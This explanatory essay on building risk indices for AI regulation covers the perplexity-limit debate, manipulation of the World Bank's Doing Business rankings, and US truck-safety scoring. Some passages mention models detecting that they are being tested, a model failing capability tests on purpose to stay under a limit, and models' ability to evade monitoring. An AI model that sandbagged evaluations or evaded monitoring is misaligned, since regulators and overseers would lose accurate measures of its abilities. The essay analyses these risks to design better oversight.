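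### A score that companies would want to be bad

Companies want to look strong on a leaderboard, but they have a reason to look weak if a score limits what they may build. That possibility was central to an argument in late 2026 about a measure called perplexity.

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as programming and gets feedback on the results. Perplexity measures the first stage. If the model gave probability p<sub>i</sub> to the token that really came next, then over N tokens of text it has not seen before:

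log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p<sub>1</sub> + log p<sub>2</sub> + … + log p<sub>N</sub>)

Lower values are better. Researchers also call this quantity the pretraining loss.

On November 22, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's figures although they help competitors. He argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, however it is achieved. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage, which proposes that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He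 also expects models to get better at noticing that they are being tested, which would make a measure that doesn't depend on their cooperation more valuable.

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

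Anthropic's chief science officer answered on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), sets them out:

- **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 for overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
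- **Companies can make the number worse at almost no cost.** Changes to the training method can raise the loss without weakening the model.
- **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries more risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

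The first drawback has the most evidence. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI's figures barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as the best models' scores (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). A limit might therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doubts.

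*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of the second drawback. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but a smaller distortion would be harder to see. If a company trained its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of one in ten billion, the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.023 (using natural logarithms), which is more than the difference between 0.68 and 0.7.

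Honest companies can also report loss figures that aren't comparable. For example, two models might both give a word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token, while the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half. With logarithms to base 2, the first has a loss of 2 per token and the second a loss of 1, though they predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring the loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove this particular problem.

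Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They expect that others would notice blatant cheating and that the industry could amend the standard, provided a competent third party reads the training code and data and tries to draw out hidden abilities. They also warn of an overhang, in which companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause and could use them all at once when it ended. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan proposes instead to keep the loss and also track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

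Using more measures makes gaming harder, but some of Kaplan's measures can still be gamed. A company near a limit could have its model fail some capability tests on purpose. However, the company also wants customers to see a strong model, so the regulator could easily spot a gap between the advertised score and the reported one. This check would not work for a model that the company keeps for its own use.

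### The World Bank's Doing Business rankings

The best-documented case of builders altering their own index comes from the World Bank. Its *Doing Business* report, first published in 2003, measured how hard it was to start a company, pay taxes or get a building permit, and eventually ranked 190 economies by the combined score. Governments took the ranks seriously, and in 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia climb from 120th place to 20th by 2018. The report covered only the largest business city in most countries, and two cities in the most populous ones, so Russia could rise by reforming only Moscow and St Petersburg. Russia ranked 28th in the last edition.

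China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business index, and its officials complained. A draft of the next report put it at 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. According to a September 2021 report by WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank later hired to investigate, staff first looked at ways to change the method, such as counting Hong Kong's data as part of China's. They then changed China's data on starting a business, legal rights of borrowers and lenders, and paying taxes. China's published rank was again 78th.

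WilmerHale concluded that the pressure came from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and one of her advisers. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings. The Fund's board decided that the evidence did not conclusively show she had played an improper role.

Staff also altered data for the 2020 edition. WilmerHale found that someone at the Bank wanted to reward Saudi Arabia, which was buying advice from it, and to keep Jordan from the top of a list of the countries that had improved most. The Bank published corrected ranks in December 2020:

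| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

Outsiders could not easily have noticed the change to China's data, because it kept the country's rank the same. Recalculating the index with other weights would not have revealed it either, since every version would have used the same false answers. The change became known in June 2020, almost three years after the China report, because employees reported it inside the Bank. WilmerHale wrote that staff had feared retaliation. The Bank paused the report series in August 2020 and ended it in September 2021.

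An earlier dispute concerned the formula. Chile fell from 34th to 57th during the presidency of Michelle Bachelet, a socialist. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method explained almost all of the fall, and apologised to Chile. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the figures using the same method for every year, and the swings largely disappeared. Romer later said that he had not meant to accuse anyone of manipulation, and an outside audit found no sign of it. A change of method made in good faith can look like a politically motivated one, as the party-based versions of California's index also suggest. The Bank would have avoided much of the suspicion if it had also published each new edition under the old method.

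The replacement, *Business Ready*, came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives each economy separate scores for its regulations, its public services and how efficiently firms can use them, with no overall ranking. The Bank surveys companies as well as legal experts, and publishes the detailed data so that others can repeat the calculations. An outside panel heard that governments had pressed local lawyers for favorable answers under the old report. Governments can still do this, but one lawyer's answer has less influence when thousands of firms also respond.

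An AI regulator could have the same conflict of interest as the Bank. A ministry that ranks AI companies by risk may also be asking one of them to build a data centre in a region with high unemployment and buying software from another.

### What protects an index

**Audited data.** A regulator can draw a random sample from a company's logs and check how much of it the company reported. If inspectors sample 50 harmful events from the logs of the firm that passed on 20 incidents, and only 10 of the 50 had been reported, the reporting rate is about 20 percent and the estimated total is about 100. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 180, but even 60 is three times what the firm reported. The method finds only harms that leave a trace in the logs, and outsiders have to trust the auditor because the logs contain private conversations.

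American aviation has the longest record of protected reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty. NASA removes the names and warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. The protection encourages people to report but makes the reports useless for ranking airlines. An AI regulator would have to keep protected reports out of the index and use them to learn what the index is missing.

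Protecting individual employees costs much less. The Doing Business case depended on staff who were willing to speak up, and they might have done so earlier if they had had less to fear. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. Whistleblowers may be the only way to discover that someone has falsified indicator data, though they can't supply that data themselves.

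Companies can't train a model on questions they have never seen, which is why Artificial Analysis has moved much of its index to private tests. This protection is weaker when a scored company can see the test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this arrangement only around the time OpenAI announced its record score. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI withheld some of them from it. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders could not rule it out.

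Replacing the indicators regularly has a similar effect on companies that prepare for the test, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. It also gives the builder a new chance to adjust the formula every year. It is reasonable to keep test questions secret until the tester retires them. A secret formula is much harder to defend, because it would hide the kind of change that people suspected in Chile's case. It would also do little to stop companies from underreporting incidents, since underreporting lowers a company's score under almost any formula.

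Separating the people who build an index from those who use it can reduce the pressure to manipulate scores. The World Bank lent money to the countries it ranked, sold them advice and asked them for capital. Moving the index to a statistics office with its own budget would remove some of the pressure those ties created. California has only partly separated the two groups, since the scientists at OEHHA and the officials who set the cutoff both belong to CalEPA.

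Independence doesn't help much if the companies control what the independent body may publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had an early form of this access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know which conclusions they can't check. A regulator's index that rests on confidential figures could carry the same kind of notice beside each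 score.

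## From score to regulatory action

A regulator with an index must decide what action each score leads to. The simplest rule is a cutoff like California's, but small errors in the data can change whether inspectors visit a product near the cutoff.

### What happens at a cutoff

Suppose a regulator inspects every product that scores above 0.40, and two products have true scores of 0.41 and 0.39. Errors in the data typically push a measured score up or down by about 0.05. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the riskier product has a 58 percent chance of scoring above the cutoff, and the safer one has a 42 percent chance. The regulator inspects both products or neither about half the time, only the riskier one 34 percent of the time, and only the safer one 18 percent of the time.

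| Method | What happens to these two products | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | Often a full inspection for one and nothing for the other | Small errors decide |
| Tiers, such as a letter above 0.30, a questionnaire above 0.45 and an inspection above 0.60 | Usually a letter for both | More boundaries to argue about |
| Uncertainty bands | Questions for both, because both ranges include 0.40 | Companies that disclose little get wide bands |
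| Review by officials | An official reads both files and chooses | Slow, and open to lobbying |

Tiers reduce the consequences of each error, though they don't remove the errors. With bands, the regulator inspects at once only if a product's whole range lies above the cutoff, or if the top of the range does and the company won't answer its questions. Officials can act on facts that no indicator covers, and the regulator can check their judgement by recording each time they overrule the score. The regulator could then see whether they mostly moved large companies down the list.

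Tiers and bands suit early steps that take few resources, while review suits the more resource-intensive ones. An American truck safety programme works partly this way, and auditors have compared its scores with later outcomes.

### How the US ranks trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) oversees about 550,000 active truck and bus companies, known as carriers. It investigates about 15,000 a year, according to the National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017). Since 2010 it has chosen many of them with its Safety Measurement System. FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) sets out the steps:

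1. Inspectors, often state police, check trucks and drivers at the roadside about 3.5 million times a year and record violations.
2. FMCSA sorts the violations into six categories, which are unsafe driving, driving hours, vehicle maintenance, drugs and alcohol, hazardous materials, and driver fitness (licences and medical checks). A seventh category covers past crashes.
3. Each violation gets a weight from 1 to 10 for its link to crashes. Recent violations count more, and those older than 24 months drop out.
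4. FMCSA divides the weighted total by the number of inspections. For unsafe driving and crashes it divides by the number of vehicles, adjusted for mileage.
5. It ranks each carrier against others with a similar number of inspections, violations or crashes. The result is a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is worst.
6. Carriers at or above a threshold get priority. For most carriers the threshold is 65 for unsafe driving, driving hours and crashes, and 80 for the rest. Bus companies face lower thresholds because their crashes tend to do more harm.

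A carrier also gets an alert for the next 12 months, whatever its percentile, if an investigation finds a very serious violation, such as using a driver known to have tested positive for drugs.

FMCSA doesn't add the seven percentiles together, and its manual warns that a weight of 5 in one category isn't equivalent to a 5 in another.

A carrier with a poor percentile usually gets a warning letter first. In the 2012 fiscal year, FMCSA sent 24,126 warning letters, conducted about 17,000 on-site investigations, and ordered 855 carriers to stop operating after an unsatisfactory safety rating. FMCSA can give that rating only after an investigator visits. A mistaken percentile may therefore lead to a letter or a visit, but FMCSA can't close the business without further evidence.

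### Whether the scores predicted crashes

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, rebuilt the system from FMCSA's data. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) scored about 315,000 carriers on their records from December 2007 to December 2009 and then counted their crashes over the next 18 months.

Carriers that FMCSA's rules labelled "high risk", mostly because they did badly in several categories, had 8.4 crashes per 100 vehicles, while the rate for all carriers in the study works out at 3.4. But only 39 percent of the high-risk carriers crashed at all, so FMCSA could have ended up investigating more than 4,000 that did not.

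GAO blamed sparse data. About two-thirds of carriers had fewer than four vehicles, and inspectors rarely checked many of them. One more violation raises the violation rate 20 times as much for a carrier with five inspections as for one with 100. A one-truck carrier with two inspections that found unsafe driving had too little data for FMCSA to act on. A third such inspection would probably have put it straight above the threshold.

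The violations were also weak evidence of crash risk. For 593 of the about 750 rules that GAO examined, fewer than 1 percent of carriers had a violation. Only two violations had a substantial and reliable link to crashes in every test. In the driver fitness category and the drugs and alcohol category, carriers above the threshold had fewer crashes per vehicle than scored carriers below it.

GAO then tried a stricter rule, which scored only carriers with at least 20 inspections or 20 vehicles, depending on the category.

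| | FMCSA's rule | GAO's stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers with at least one score | 28% | 14% |
| Carriers labelled high risk | 7,201 | 6,007 |
| Share of those that later crashed | 39% | 67% |
| Their crashes per 100 vehicles | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Their share of all crashes | 10.5% | 19.1% |

The crash rate per vehicle hardly changed, so the rise from 39 to 67 percent came mostly from the stricter rule picking bigger companies. GAO's figures imply that its high-risk carriers averaged about 46 vehicles, compared with 21 under FMCSA's rule, and a company with more trucks has more chances to crash. The high-risk group's crash rate was more than twice the average, but a one-truck carrier with that rate would still have a 92 percent chance of going 18 months without a crash, so a clean record would not show that FMCSA was wrong to investigate it.

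The stricter rule still has a strong argument in its favour. If investigating a small company takes as much effort as investigating a large one, it would direct FMCSA to carriers that average 3.8 later crashes instead of 1.8. But 86 percent of carriers would have no score. FMCSA defends its lower standard by arguing that a stricter one would put a large part of the industry out of reach, and that small carriers above the threshold have repeatedly shown risky behaviour despite little time on the road.

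An appendix to the GAO report illustrates a gentler remedy, empirical Bayes estimation, which pulls a rate towards the average when there is little data behind it. In a simple form, with v violations in n inspections and an average rate of m:

adjusted rate = (v + k × m) ÷ (n + k)

The constant k sets how strongly the formula pulls a carrier's rate toward the average, m. With m = 0.2 and k = 10, the rate for a carrier with 3 violations in 5 inspections drops from 0.60 to 0.33, while the rate for one with 60 in 100 drops only to 0.56. An AI regulator could adjust incidents per million users in the same way, so that a single report about a product with few users wouldn't put it at the top of the list.

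### The 2017 review and the changes since

Congress ordered a second review in 2015. The National Academies panel argued that predicting which carriers will crash is extremely difficult, because crashes are rare and have many causes, some of which nobody records. It thought FMCSA had the easier task of finding carriers that neglect safe practices and pushing them to improve. According to FMCSA's slides, the panel found that the system is a defensible way to rank carriers but lacks "a principled scientific approach".

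The main recommendation in the National Academies' *New Report Finds FMCSA’s Safety Measurement System to Be Conceptually Sound* (2017) was to develop an item response theory model within two years. Item response theory is used to score exams and also underlies some AI capability indices. The model would treat each type of violation like an exam question and estimate a carrier's hidden "safety culture" from the pattern across all violation types.

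FMCSA tested such a model and rejected it as too complex and not accurate enough at picking carriers to investigate. The main trucking and bus associations supported that decision, partly because carriers need to understand their scores. The Truck Safety Coalition suggested running the model alongside the existing system. That seems better, since later crashes would have shown which was more accurate.

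FMCSA proposed a simpler redesign in 2023, and FMCSA's *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) announced that it would go ahead.

| Feature | Method in force in June 2026 | Redesign announced in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | More than 950 separate ones | 116 groups |
| Weights | 1 to 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Comparison with other carriers | Fixed groups, so one more inspection can move a carrier to a new group and shift its percentile | Percentiles designed to avoid those jumps |
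| Drugs and alcohol | Separate category | Mostly part of unsafe driving |
| Driver fitness threshold for most carriers | 80 | 90 |

FMCSA found that whether a violation had occurred mattered more than giving each violation its own weight. In the agency's own test, the redesign would prioritize 3 percent more carriers than the present system, and their crash rate would be 10 percent higher. The carriers the redesign selected had 7.77 crashes per 100 vehicles, compared with 5.00 nationally. This is a modest gain for years of work, since the present system already provided most of the value.

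FMCSA announced the redesign without a start date (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2024), and the June 2026 manual still describes the old structure. Smaller changes have taken effect, though. Since 2020, FMCSA has excluded crashes that it judges the carrier could not have prevented. Since 2025, a carrier with an implausibly extreme unsafe driving figure has automatically received the worst percentile, so bad data no longer shifts other carriers' ranks. States must now meet deadlines and explain any refusal to correct a carrier's record, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA's DataQs revisions now implemented nationwide* (2026).

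The most important change may be to how FMCSA uses the percentiles. It proposed basing decisions about a carrier's fitness to operate partly on the same data, but had withdrawn the plan by 2020, as GAO confirmed. Congress also told it to stop publishing freight carriers' percentiles. Before that, insurers and shippers were using them, and the Defense Department had included them in its criteria for moving munitions, despite a disclaimer that readers should not draw conclusions about a carrier's safety from them.

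### What an equivalent check for AI would need

The truck test was possible because police record crashes whether or not a carrier has a high score. States fail to report many crashes, but the score doesn't cause those gaps. An AI regulator that built its index from press reports up to 2026 and tested it against press reports from 2027 would not have an independent check. If journalists write mostly about chatbots in both periods, the index will look accurate even if chatbots aren't the most harmful use.

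The outcomes used to test the scores would have to come from people who don't know the scores and don't supply the data behind them. Hospitals and coroners could record deaths and injuries, equality bodies could record complaints of hiring discrimination, and banks could record fraud losses. Someone would also have to record whether AI played a part. The regulator should freeze its scores on a set date and count only harm that happens later.

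Testing an index also requires many recorded harms. GAO had about 120,000 crashes to work with. Suppose an index splits AI products into two groups with equal numbers of users, and the high-scoring group really causes twice as much harm. If the records show 20 harms against 10, the gap of 10 is less than twice the standard deviation expected from chance (about 5.5), so it could plausibly be chance. With 200 harms against 100, the gap is almost six standard deviations. A regulator could test its index on common harms within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare for such a test.

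Successful inspections also distort the check, because if the top-ranked companies fix their products after a visit, the index will seem to have picked the wrong companies. When FMCSA first tried its programme in 2008, it dealt with this by randomly assigning carriers in Colorado, Georgia, Missouri and New Jersey to the new system or the old one and following them for 29 months. It would be wrong for an AI regulator to leave the most dangerous products alone for comparison, but it could randomly choose which products in the middle of the list to inspect first.

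### Why working down the list can waste a budget

Even an accurate ranking can be a poor guide to spending. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, compares two common principles for spending a safety budget. The first is to choose the set of projects that together reduce risk the most, and the second is to rank projects and fund them from the top until the money runs out. He shows that the two principles conflict when the benefits of different projects are correlated, as they often are.

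In a hypothetical case, a regulator can fund two of three projects. Working on risk X alone would reduce harm by 9 units, on Y alone by 8, and on Z alone by 5. But X and Y have the same cause, such as a fault in a model that two companion chatbots share, and one safeguard would remove it for both.

| Projects funded | Total reduction |
|---|---|
| X and Y, the top two on the list | 9 |
| Y and Z | 13 |
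| X and Z | 14 |

Once X is done, work on Y adds nothing, while Z still adds 5. No change to the weights would fix this, because each project is scored separately and the scores don't capture the overlap between X and Y.

Correlation also matters when nobody knows whether a project will work. Suppose two projects each have a 50 percent chance of reducing harm by 10. If both rely on the same untested method of checking users' ages, the regulator has a 50 percent chance of achieving nothing. If they rely on different methods that succeed or fail independently, that chance falls to 25 percent. The expected reduction is 10 either way, but a cautious regulator would prefer the second pair.

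A simple fix is to re-rank the remaining projects after each choice by how much each would add to those already funded. Here that gives X and then Z. This method can fail when projects only work together. Requiring companies to keep logs and hiring auditors to read them each achieve little alone, so a method that adds one project at a time might never choose either.

The regulator also needs information that a risk index lacks, above all how much of each risk regulatory action can remove and at what cost. It can sensibly use the ranking to draw up a shortlist of perhaps ten products, then check which of them share a model, a supplier or a fault before deciding where to send staff.

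### One score or a dashboard

The truck programme offers new evidence for both sides of the dispute between the OECD handbook's aggregators and non-aggregators.

Supporters of a single score argue that regulators have to decide whom to inspect first, and that a formula treats a company with ties to the minister the same way as an unknown start-up. A formula can also be checked. Outsiders were able to rebuild California's and show how much its list depends on its builders' choices, and GAO could test FMCSA's "high risk" label because fixed rules produced it. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, likewise prefers simple quantitative models, with managers reviewing the results, to qualitative rankings.

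Supporters of a dashboard reply that a formula's weights settle political questions in advance and out of sight, by fixing trade-offs between harms for every future case. They would leave those trade-offs to elected officials. An inspector also can't tell from a total what to do. A chatbot with many child users needs different attention from a coding agent that can break into computers, just as a company with bad brakes needs a mechanic and one with exhausted drivers needs a new schedule. A bad indicator does less damage when it stands alone. GAO could see that the drugs and alcohol category was pointing the wrong way because FMCSA kept it separate. Inside a total, it would have made every score a little less accurate without readers being able to tell.

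The dashboard argument is right that inspectors and the public need to see the separate indicators, but it is weaker on how an agency should decide which cases to take first. FMCSA publishes no total score, but it chose carriers for its most thorough investigations by counting how many categories were above their thresholds, and that count is itself a crude index. Whether an agency needs a combined score therefore depends on whether different problems compete for the same staff. If one team tests models and another handles consumer complaints, each can set priorities from its own indicators. If one team does both, a score that orders its work, shown beside the separate indicators, is better than an unwritten compromise.

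No one knows how much either method improves decisions. Many organisations use risk matrices, but Cox found little rigorous research on whether they lead to better decisions. AI regulators have not yet provided an index that researchers could study.

### A combined design

A regulator could combine the two approaches, with triggers for catastrophic capabilities and a score for everything else.

**Triggers.** Some events should lead to action before anyone proves harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify similar treatment for AI: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the resulting harm. A model that gives real help with a biological weapon would qualify, because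 the developer may see the conversation but not what the user does next.

Each remaining product gets a score based on incidents, exposure and vulnerability. The score can leave out capability because the trigger already covers it. Slow, widespread harms such as chatbots' effects on mental health also need tolerance-based monitoring, since a yearly ranking could miss a sudden rise.

The regulator publishes a range for each product instead of a single figure. In the invented example, the records may hold as few as a tenth of the real incidents, and vulnerability may count as much as the other two indicators or twice as much. Min–max scaling covers the three remaining uses, with the recorded counts as fixed endpoints and a maximum value of 1.

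| AI use | Score from the records, equal weights | Range | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | None, because capability of 90 sets off the trigger | None | Safety tests by specialists |
| Companion chatbots | 0.83 | 0.83–0.88 | Inspection |
| Hiring software | 0.36 | 0.27–0.67 | Request for logs |
| Medical triage | 0.17 | 0.17–0.31 | Request for logs |

Chatbots clearly rank above the other two scored uses. Hiring software probably comes next, but its range overlaps with triage's, so the regulator asks for better data on both before sending anyone. The triage score also needs a warning because it is based on only 10 incidents. GAO mentions that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a threshold of about 16 when deciding whether to withhold a rate or publish it with a caveat.

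None of this works without data that regulators mostly don't have today. The suppliers would be:

| Data | Who would have to supply it | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Results of dangerous-capability tests without safeguards | Developers, with a government testing body to repeat them | Triggers |
| Thefts of model weights and losses of control | Developers, under a legal duty | Triggers |
| Incidents | Companies, plus public databases in a separate column | Score and ranges |
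| Users by age group | Companies that run the products | Score |
| People subject to a system they don't use, such as job applicants | Employers, hospitals and other organisations that buy the software | Score |
| Which products share a model or supplier | Companies that build products on other firms' models | Choosing projects that don't overlap |
| Deaths, fraud losses, upheld complaints | Coroners, hospitals, banks, equality bodies, courts | Checking the score, never calculating it |

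The last row may be the hardest to fill, although it requires nothing from AI companies. Coroners have no obvious reason to mention a chatbot on their forms, and an equality body may not ask whether software rejected an applicant. Adding a question about AI to existing forms would cost little, but it would be several years before anyone could use the answers to test an index.
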